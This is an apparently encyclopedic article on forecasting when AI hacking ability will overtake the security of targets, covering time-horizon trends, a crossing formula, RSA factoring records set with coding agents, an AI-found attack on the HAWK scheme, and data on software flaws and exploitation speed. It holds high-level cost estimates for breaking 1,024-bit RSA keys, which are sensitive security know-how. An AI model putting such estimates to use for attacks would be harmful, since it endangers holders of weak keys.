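# Forecasting What Advanced AI Could Do from the Gap Between Cyber Capability and Security

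## The idea of forecasting AI from the gap between attack and defence

Forecasting from the capability-security gap is a method for estimating when AI systems will be able to break into computer systems that now withstand them. A forecaster measures how difficult a target an AI can break into and how difficult a particular target is, then projects both forward. The gap is the difference between the two. The date it closes matters for security planning and may also indicate general AI progress, since an AI that can do hacking that would take experts months might also manage other skilled work of that length.

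Computer security suits this kind of forecast better than most fields. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects some of AI's largest and earliest effects there, because the work is entirely digital and models can generate their own practice data. The method is weaker at measuring defence. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2026), a rapid review by the US science academies, compares the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than they secured them. It was easy to demonstrate capability then but hard to quantify security, and forecasters still face roughly the same problem.

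### The terms, with a safe as the example

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a working method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate jobs, and the second can take longer. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. If the system were a safe, the vulnerability would be weak hinges, the exploit a technique for cutting them, and the patch stronger hinges. A patch protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it.

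A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker does not know of it, as when the safe's manufacturer does not know about the flaw in the hinges. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers any attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, also records a looser sense, in which a flaw becomes public before a fix is available, whether or not the maker knew. NIST's *vulnerability* entry lists more than a dozen wordings, many of which include weaknesses in an organisation's procedures. Under those wordings, a help desk that resets passwords for any caller would count as a vulnerability, even if the organisation's software were secure.

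Required effort is the number of hours of skilled human work needed to break a given target. The idea is an old one for safes. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* (2002) required safes used by distributors of tightly controlled drugs to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, surreptitious entry for 30 man-minutes and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours. A burglar willing to force the safe open needs to beat only the smallest of those numbers. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, made the same point about software by defining a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability in it. Schechter measured money rather than hours, but both measures depend on the easiest way in.

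The matching measure for AI is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on 170 software and research tasks and gave models the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against human completion time and read off the task length where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

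The doubling time is the number of months the horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimate it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives shorter doubling times for hacking tasks.

### From two trends to a date

The inference runs as follows:

1. Measure the AI's time horizon on hacking tasks, and its doubling time.
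2. Estimate the target's required effort, also in expert hours, and how fast that is changing.
3. Assume that both trends continue.
4. Calculate when the horizon reaches the required effort.
5. Infer what an AI of that ability could do, against this target and elsewhere.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, put dates on both halves, AI hacking ability and the security of AI companies, through the end of 2027.

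The arithmetic in step 4 is short. Call the horizon today H and let it double every D months. Call the required effort today S and let it double every E months. After t months the horizon is H × 2^(t/D) and the required effort is S × 2^(t/E). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

t = log₂(S/H) / (1/D − 1/E)

The top of the fraction is the number of doublings that separate attacker from target today, and the bottom is the number the attacker gains on the target each month. If security is fixed, 1/E is zero and the wait is the number of doublings times D. If E is no longer than D, the target hardens at least as fast as the attacker improves, so H never reaches S if it starts below it.

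The forecast depends heavily on its inputs. In an invented example, an AI has a 4-hour horizon and a target needs 256 hours of expert work. The horizon would have to grow 64-fold, or double six times, to match the target.

| Horizon doubles every | Required effort doubles every | Wait until crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | never (fixed security) | 36 months |
| 4 months | never (fixed security) | 24 months |
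| 6 months | 18 months | 54 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 144 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | no crossing |

In the third row the target has hardened to 2,048 hours by the time the AI catches up with it.

At a crossing, the AI has only even odds of succeeding on tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, so with a six-month doubling time, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability would wait about 14 months longer. An attacker can try repeatedly, but this helps only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A particular 256-hour target might belong to any of these three groups.

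### Errors in level and errors in rate

Suppose the starting measurement is wrong by a factor of four, so that the target needs either 1,024 hours or 64. With fixed security and a six-month doubling time, the forecast changes from 36 months to 48 or 24. A fourfold error in the horizon would have the same effect, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two. The method's main attraction is that large measurement errors change the forecast fairly little. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the time-horizon study, estimates that even a tenfold error in level moves an arrival date by only about two years.

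Real measurements have errors about this large. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are about three and a half doublings apart. At six months per doubling, this uncertainty about the AI's current capability spreads the estimated crossing date over 21 months.

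An error in rate, unlike an error in level, grows with the distance to the target because it repeats with every doubling. If D is 4 months when the forecaster believed 6, the date is off by 12 months for a target six doublings away and by 24 months for one twelve doublings away. A fourfold error in level would shift the date by 12 months in both cases. Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model and a doubling time of 218 days, and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon added 0.6 years to the projection, while doubling the doubling time added 4.8 years.

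All of this assumes that security is fixed. If the target's security is also improving, the method is less forgiving of errors. The fourfold error shifts the date by 18 months instead of 12 if required effort doubles every 18 months, and by four years if it doubles every 8 months. The rate of hardening is then the most important input. Changing E, the doubling time of required effort, from 8 months to 7 moves the crossing from 12 years away to 21. The method therefore gives usable dates when attack capability is growing much faster than required effort, but nearly useless ones when the two rates are close.

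### What has to be true

Four assumptions carry the forecast, and they are not equally safe.

One is that the trend continues. Past data cannot settle whether it will. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four models to METR's results and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues say that limits on computing power could slow growth, and that AI that does AI research could speed it up. Some recent progress has been faster than expected. The older doubling rate implied a software horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and early that year a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month before already felt much too conservative.

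The method also needs security to be measurable and predictable, which looks like the weakest of its four requirements. Schechter proposed a way to measure it. A company that buys a working exploit for a product has an upper bound on the cost of breaking it. A company that offers a standing reward for flaws in its own product, and fixes each one until the reports stop, has a lower bound. Both bounds apply to one product at one moment. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that conditions keep changing as new vulnerabilities emerge and existing ones are patched. The effort required to break a product therefore drops suddenly when somebody finds an easy way in and rises suddenly when the maker closes it, and a single doubling time E doesn't capture these changes. Errors in the estimated level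 of security could also be far larger than fourfold. Lohn mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that vary by six orders of magnitude. A millionfold uncertainty in S would be about 20 doublings, or ten years at six months each.

Another problem is that the formula gives attack and defence separate doubling times, even though defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, so growth in H may also raise S, provided that somebody writes and installs the patches.

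The tests also have to resemble real targets. In METR's tasks, a program scores the result, the environment mostly stays still unless the AI acts on it, no opponent responds, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. A defended network differs on most of these points, and AISI says its own trend does not show how AI would fare against defended, real-world systems. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks but improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner ones, which is somewhat reassuring. If that holds for hacking, unrealistic tests misjudge AI's level of ability more than its rate of improvement, which is the less serious error. None of the tasks was very messy, though, so the finding may not apply to a guarded company network.

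Measuring tasks in hours of human work can mislead, because the hours depend on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If a forecaster measures required effort in insiders' hours and the horizon in outsiders' hours, the forecast will be off by 14 to 25 months, assuming the horizon doubles every six months.

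The last assumption is that cyber ability is evidence about other abilities. Only the broader use of the forecast, in step 5, depends on it. METR applied the time-horizon method to other domains and found horizons for mathematics fairly close to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision. It also found similar exponential trends across domains, so the rate of progress may carry over even though the level of ability does not. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* is more sceptical. It argues that nobody watching earlier AI tests could have anticipated that reading comprehension scores would take off after 2016, and that performance on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on another. A forecast date for hacking is therefore at best weak evidence about when AI could, say, run a laboratory.

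### Could do and will do

If all four assumptions hold and the crossing happens when forecast, an AI could break the target about half the time. An attack would still require someone who has access to the model, wants what the target holds, and thinks the gain is worth the cost and risk. Schechter gives the example of a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000. It is strong enough to guard $100 from a thief who wants money, as long as the thief cannot reuse the attack on other victims, but it might not stop a government, whose reasons are different. States with the ability to carry out cyberattacks do not always rely on it. Lohn points to the somewhat limited role of cyber operations in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

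Attackers can also use AI more without any crossing. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites OpenAI's reports that malicious users often use AI to speed up methods they already have, and an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that only highly capable attackers are likely to get the full potential out of frontier models in the near term. Cheaper phishing and quicker reuse of public exploits can do a lot of damage to targets that never took much effort to breach. The number of attacks is therefore a poor check on a crossing date. Break-ins at badly patched companies can surge while AI is still unable to break a hard target, and AI may already be able to break one during a year with few attacks.

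## Factoring records and the choice of key sizes

The method's hardest requirement is a measure of how strong the target is, and encryption comes closer to meeting it than most of computer security. Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have competed in public to break ever longer keys, and cryptographers have used projections of that progress to decide how long new keys should be. Some of those projections are now about 25 years old and can be checked against actual progress.

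### RSA and the length of a key

RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, lets anyone encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. The owner picks two secret prime numbers, such as 61 and 53, and publishes their product, 3,233, along with an exponent, such as 17. A sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the 17th power, divides by 3,233 and sends the remainder. The owner recovers the message by doing the same to that remainder with a secret exponent, 2,753. Multiplying the secret exponent by 17 and dividing by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3,120 leaves a remainder of 1, so anyone who knows the two primes can calculate it quickly. For a properly made key, nobody has published a practical way to find the secret exponent without the primes. Owners also use the secret exponent to sign documents, so an attacker who factors the product can read the owner's messages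 and forge the owner's signature.

A person with a pocket calculator can factor 3,233. A computer can multiply two primes with hundreds of digits in a fraction of a second, but factoring the product can take thousands of years of processor time. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports that factoring one such product took the equivalent of 2,000 years of computing on a single processor core. That number is 768 binary digits, or bits, long, and cryptographers define the length of an RSA key as the length of such a product in bits.

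The attackers' public record and the defender's choice of key size are therefore both measured in bits. The record is 896 bits as of December 2026. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists official minimums of 2,048 bits from the US and French standards bodies and about 3,000 from Germany's. Nobody has to guess how many expert hours the target would take, because software does the factoring and nearly all the work is machine time.

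Equal steps in length are not equal steps in difficulty, though. The best known method for large keys, the number field sieve, takes an amount of work that grows roughly as

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so it is good only for rough ratios. It puts a 1,024-bit key at about 30 times the work of an 896-bit key, and a 2,048-bit key at more than a billion times the work of a 1,024-bit one. Doubling the length slows the owner's own computers only several-fold. Defenders can thus buy an enormous lead cheaply, which people who defend ordinary software cannot do.

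### Two ways of projecting the attackers

Richard Brent, an Australian mathematician, published a rule for dating future records in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (2000). In the formula above, the logarithm of the work grows roughly with the cube root of the number's length. If the effort that people put into factoring grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. The cube root of the record length should then rise along a straight line. Brent fitted such a line to past records:

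year = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6

where D is the number of decimal digits. For 232 digits the cube root is about 6.14, and the rule gives the end of 2009. This is the crossing calculation from the previous section with security fixed, since a key, once chosen, does not get longer.

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) estimated what key length would be out of reach of a well-funded attacker, including one who never published anything. They started from DES, an older US standard cipher with 56-bit keys, which they assumed was strong enough until 1982. They also assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, that attackers' budgets double every ten years, and that better methods halve the work of factoring every 18 months. They considered a key long enough in a given year if breaking it would be as far out of reach then as breaking DES was in 1982.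 Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

With their default settings, 1,024 bits were enough only until 2002, the year after the paper appeared, and 2,048 bits until about 2023. Brent's rule predicts the first public factoring of a 1,024-bit number in 2018. The two dates for 1,024 bits differ by 16 years mostly because they serve different purposes. A forecast of records needs the most likely date, while someone choosing keys needs a date before which a break is very unlikely.

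### Brent's rule against the records

The table compares the rule with the records that came after it.

| Bits | Digits | Date from the rule | Public factoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 663 | 200 | early 2006 | May 2005 | 8 months early |
| 768 | 232 | late 2009 | December 2009 | none |
| 795 | 240 | late 2010 | December 2019 | 9 years late |
| 829 | 250 | early 2012 | early 2020 | 8 years late |
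| 862 | 260 | early 2013 | 3 September 2026 | 13½ years late |
| 896 | 270 | early 2014 | 19 September 2026 | 12½ years late |
| 1,024 | 309 | early 2018 | none by December 2026 | almost 9 years late so far |

The rule predicted the date of the 768-bit record accurately almost ten years ahead. This was a very good forecast, but partly luck, since rounding in the rule's two constants alone can move the date by a few weeks. The rule later failed badly. It implies a record of about 407 digits, or 1,350 bits, for September 2026.

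ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* projected that the trend would continue, as Brent had. This announcement of the 768-bit result extrapolated from 512 bits in 1999, 663 in 2005 and 768 in 2009, and concluded that 1,024-bit keys would be similarly vulnerable within a decade. That forecast is harder to prove wrong, because a key can be vulnerable even if nobody has publicly broken it.

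### Why the public record fell behind

Under the work formula, going from 768 to 1,024 bits multiplies the work by about 1,200. On Brent's line, that increase takes eight years, so the work behind the record would have had to double every nine or ten months. Hardware that doubles in power every 18 months would supply about half of those doublings, and the rest would have had to come from better methods and bigger budgets. Over the decade after the 768-bit record, the work behind the public record actually doubled about once every four years.

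Slower improvement in processors accounts for part of the shortfall. Factoring the 768-bit number took a little under 2,000 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) gives roughly 2,700 for the 829-bit number. The larger number required about six times as much work, so each core-year achieved four or five times as much as before, a modest gain for ten years of hardware and software progress combined.

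But the teams also used only about a third more core-years than a decade earlier, and core-years had become cheaper since. They had little reason to use more. RSA Laboratories, which set the challenge numbers, had stopped offering prizes, and Scientific American quoted its view that the industry no longer needed them. New keys were already far longer than the record. The remaining motive was mostly professional. In UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, a member of the 829-bit team, said that regular records are necessary for updating recommendations on key size.

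Records for the quadratic sieve, an older factoring method, lagged even further because few people competed to set them. According to *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), which reports the latest record, a 135-digit record from 2002 stood until June 2020. The person who beat it factored a 140-digit number in about 6,000 core-hours, or four days on a 64-core machine. Many universities could have done that years earlier, so the unchanged record greatly understated what people were able to do.

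A public record is a lower bound on what attackers can do, and the bound can be loose. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm*, written when the record was 663 bits, described progress as on track to reach 1,024 bits by 2018, but added that moderately large jumps depended mainly on committing resources. It cited an estimate that a $10 million machine built with 2003 technology could factor a 1,024-bit number in a year. Nobody has announced building one, but an intelligence agency that did would have had good reason to keep it secret.

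Secrecy is again a concern. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports a US government statement from December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. There is no public evidence that anyone has broken 2,048-bit RSA, but the statement means that the published record lacks at least some of the current state of the art.

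### The records of September 2026

The factoring record stood at 829 bits for more than six years, then was broken twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) recounts both cases. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with Devin, its coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips used for training AI, and ran it on idle machines. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. AI's role in the earlier run was less clear at first, and *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) described that run as seemingly done without AI.

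*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the 896-bit run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Scaling up from the 829-bit record suggests that the same job would have needed about 18,000 core-years on 2020's processors and software, so each GPU did the work of roughly 600 cores. The mathematics was the same as before, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks the state of RSA, attributes the year's records to "faster engineering, not a math break".

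This makes the records hard to interpret as evidence about AI. Factoring the 896-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring the 862-bit one, and nobody's ability to factor grew that much in 16 days. Suitable GPUs had existed for years, but probably nobody had been willing to spend months rewriting the software for a result of little practical use. Coding agents greatly reduced the labor required. A forecaster who treated the jump as a measure of AI's mathematical ability would be mistaken, because it reflects easier programming and the number of idle GPUs at AI companies.

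Breaking a 1,024-bit key, at 30 times the work of the 896-bit run, would take about 900 GPU-years. The machines that did the 896-bit run, about 1,100 GPUs on average, would need some 300 days, and a fleet of 11,000 would need a month. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, the total would be about $24 million. These figures are optimistic because they assume that all the work splits easily among separate machines. Most of it, called sieving, does, but the last large step solves one enormous system of equations and needs machines that exchange data quickly. Ivezic reports that Weis thinks many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys.

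The price has probably fallen since. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record.

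Few people still depend on 1,024-bit keys for anything important. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, notes that the system of certificates behind secure websites dropped them more than a decade ago. McPherrin needed only a desktop computer to factor two 512-bit keys that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. Projections that ran early did little harm here, because they led people to move to longer keys only some years before anyone demonstrated the need. Lenstra and Verheul's cautious date of 2002 looks far too early beside the public record, but it was useful advice. The same error would matter much more to someone using a crossing date to infer what AI could do in that year.

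### HAWK

Progress in factoring has at least followed a fairly smooth curve since the number field sieve came into use. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and its designers did not get that much warning. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It was a candidate for a US standard and had passed through two rounds of expert review over two years.

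In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, worked with the model, mostly on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

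Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice would allow a faster attack, but had not established whether this was possible in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Leiden University, which had helped design HAWK, acknowledged the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to Ivezic.

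The drop from 2^64 to 2^38 is a factor of 67 million, or 26 doublings. Hardware that doubles in power every 18 months would need 39 years to give attackers the same advantage. If there had been a series of records for HAWK, it would have tracked how large a key people could break with the methods they knew, and it would have contained no sign of the new method. Brent's line includes past improvements in factoring methods only as an average rate, so it can't represent a single discovery equal to decades of ordinary progress.

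Such discoveries do not require AI. Anthropic recalls that SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of US standard-setting, turned out to be completely breakable in an hour on a laptop. This search was new in how little specialist labour it took. If $100,000 and one non-specialist can replace a team of lattice experts, many more schemes will face serious attempts to break them.

Anthropic's other results suggest that the size of the drop depends on how hard people have already looked for attacks. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, has been studied intensely for more than two decades. The model sped up the best attack of its kind on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800, or about eight to ten doublings. It did far better against LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds took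 2^86 units of work, while the model's attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Neither result threatens the full cipher. If this pattern holds, RSA, which mathematicians have been attacking since 1977, is less likely to collapse suddenly than a scheme a few years old. The evidence for a general rule is thin, though, because it comes from a handful of successes that one company chose to publish.

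## Software flaws: how fast they are found, exploited and fixed

Ordinary software has no equivalent of key length, so nobody can inspect a web browser and say how many hours of skilled work it would take to break. Researchers have instead measured how many flaws people report each year, how long each flaw survives, and how soon attackers use it. If any of these measures follows a steady trend, a forecaster could use it to estimate E, the doubling time of required effort.

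The number of flaws left in a program can be used to estimate roughly how much effort it takes to find another. If the program has a fixed stock of flaws that are all equally hard to find, the average effort needed to find the next one doubles each time the stock halves. This helps a forecaster only if the stock actually shrinks, and researchers have disagreed about whether it does for more than twenty years.

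### Whether flaws run out

The dispute goes back to 2004, when Rescorla asked, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, whether finding and publishing flaws makes software measurably safer. Rescorla selected the programs with the most entries in ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities, and estimated how old each flaw was when reported by counting from the release date of the earliest affected version. After the data were cleaned, 1,391 flaws remained.

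If searchers were using up the flaws in a release, reports about that release should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla tested this on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 and found no reliable decline in any of them. When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, reports clearly declined for 1999 but not for 1997, 1998 or 2000. Reports of all the flaws together followed a downward curve, which implies that the number of flaws left to find halves in about 2.8 years. Rescorla distrusted that curve because a study that ends in 2003 cannot include five-year-old flaws from programs released in 2000. Serious flaws, if anything, disappeared slightly more slowly than the rest.

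Two years later, Ozment and Schechter reached a different answer with cleaner data in *Milk or Wine*. They studied one operating system, OpenBSD, and traced each flaw through the project's public record of code changes to the release that introduced it. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 were already in the first release studied. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Of seven statistical models, only one fitted the data well. It estimated that the rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42 days over the period, and that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end.

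That is good evidence of improvement, but Ozment and Schechter chose a favourable case, because OpenBSD's developers had long made security a priority. The improvement was also slow, as half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived at least 2.6 years after the first release.

Neither study could measure how hard people looked for flaws, and vulnerability databases do not record the hours spent searching. Fewer reports can mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Changes in staffing may therefore explain part of any trend in reported flaws.

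*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser, covering 1,893 flaws in total. The number of known flaws per million lines of code fell with almost every OpenBSD release, and Firefox followed a similar pattern. This defensive gain lasted two decades in OpenBSD, but it came from repairing old code. The density of flaws in newly written code fluctuated without improving.

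Some of the gain is also only apparent, because recent flaws that take a long time to find are still in the code and have not been counted. Shi and colleagues found that buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, had a median life of 1,073 days if they entered OpenBSD before 2011 and 603 days if they entered later. But a flaw that entered in 2017 and appears in a study ending in 2020 cannot have lived longer than about three years, and one in ten of OpenBSD's known flaws lasted more than seven years.

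### How long attackers can keep a flaw

Public reports leave out the flaws that attackers keep to themselves. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for RAND, a US policy research organisation, used rare data on some of these. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the data covered more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, and 40% of these were still unknown to the public. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days. The owner could then expect to use it for years, since the average flaw lasted 6.9 years between its private discovery and its public disclosure. According to a passage from the study quoted by the blogger Durusau, a quarter of the flaws lasted no more than about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

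Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a given stockpile of flaws within a year. If any remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, as Rescorla assumes, outsiders find about 5.7% of all remaining flaws each year, and the number remaining takes about 12 years to halve.

These figures are uncertain. A steady yearly risk of 5.7% would give an average life of about 17 years, not 6.9. If 6.9 years is right, the stock halves in about five years instead of 12. Herr and Ablon, in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, caution that the rediscovery rate varies considerably with the length of time examined. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the dataset small and possibly unusual, and points out that public disclosure differs from discovery by a rival who stays silent. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered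 By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, put the average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three.

All of these estimates can go into the crossing formula. In the earlier example, an AI has a 4-hour time horizon that doubles every six months, and the target needs 256 hours of expert work.

| Basis for the estimate | Time for the stock of flaws to halve | Wait until crossing |
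|---|---|---|
| Rescorla's four programs | no reliable decline | 36 months |
| RAND's zero-days | 5 to 12 years | 38 to 40 months |
| Old code in OpenBSD | about 7 years | 39 months |
| Rescorla's pooled data | 2.8 years | 44 months |

Experts disagree about whether flaws run out, but the answer hardly affects this forecast. Even the fastest estimated decline, which Rescorla considered exaggerated, delays the crossing by only eight months, so a forecaster who had treated the security of existing code as constant would have made a small mistake. However, the estimates come from a time when people did the searching, and they don't show how quickly defenders could remove flaws with AI.

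### The shrinking time to exploit

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, tracks "time to exploit", the average number of days from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives the figures up to 2022, TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says* gives the 2023 figure, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2024 figure. The latest estimate is from Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review.

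| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days |

Projecting this apparent trend would have produced a poor forecast. By the end of 2022 the average had halved in roughly three years. Continuing at that pace gives about 23 days for 2023 and 14 for 2025. The actual figures were 5 and −7, and a number that keeps halving never falls below zero.

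The average can be negative because it includes zero-days, and a few of these can change it greatly. If nine flaws were exploited five days after their patches and one was exploited 115 days before its patch, the average would be −7 days, even though attackers were no faster than in 2023 on nine of the ten. Better detection of zero-days would also lower the average. The series therefore depends on at least two things, how fast attackers react to a patch and how many of the attacks that defenders notice began before there was one.

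The security vendor Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses a second measure, the number of days until a flaw enters the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. Both measures suggest that attackers are getting faster, but their latest averages differ by five weeks. Both also cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which Rapid7 puts at 0.8% of disclosures in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

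AI probably explains little of the decline so far. Most of it came before 2024, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Attackers got in through software flaws in only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. In another 11%, they talked somebody into helping them over the phone, which even same-day patching would not prevent.

### Which side gains from more searching

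AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to look for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, attackers can gain at first and defenders later. Software flaws are one of their examples.

In a simple example, a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it independently, each finds the same share p of the flaws, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average.

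| Share that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 19 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 75% | 19 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's fixes remove almost none of the attacker's. RAND's 5.7% suggests that human searchers were in this position. When both search thoroughly, they find nearly the same flaws, and the defender fixes most of what the attacker finds. The number of flaws that only the attacker has peaks when each side finds half. Because an attacker often needs only one flaw, thorough searching protects the defender less than the table suggests. If both sides find 99% of flaws, the chance that at least one usable flaw is left is still about 63%. It falls below 10% at 99.9%.

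The calculation assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a fraction f of them, the attacker can still use 100 × p × (1 − f × p) flaws. With f at 80%, that number peaks at 31, then falls to 20 when both sides find everything. With f at 50% or less, it never falls, so more searching always helps the attacker, however good the defender's tools are. A flaw counts as fixed here only if the people who run the software have installed the patch.

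The result also depends on the stock staying at 100 flaws. Developers keep adding code that contains new flaws, and a stronger searcher may find flaws that neither side could find before. Either one moves both sides back up the table. Defenders do best when they have the better tools. If the defender finds and fixes 75% of the flaws and the attacker's weaker tools find only 25%, the attacker has about 6 left to use. If both sides had tools that find 75%, the attacker would have about 19.

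### Lohn's arguments for each side

Searching for flaws is only part of the contest between attackers and defenders. Lohn reviewed the wider debate and collected nine arguments that each side has an advantage.

| For defence | For attack |
|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defence can be resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
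| Defenders can supply resources locally | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through all the defences | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defence has to be reliable |
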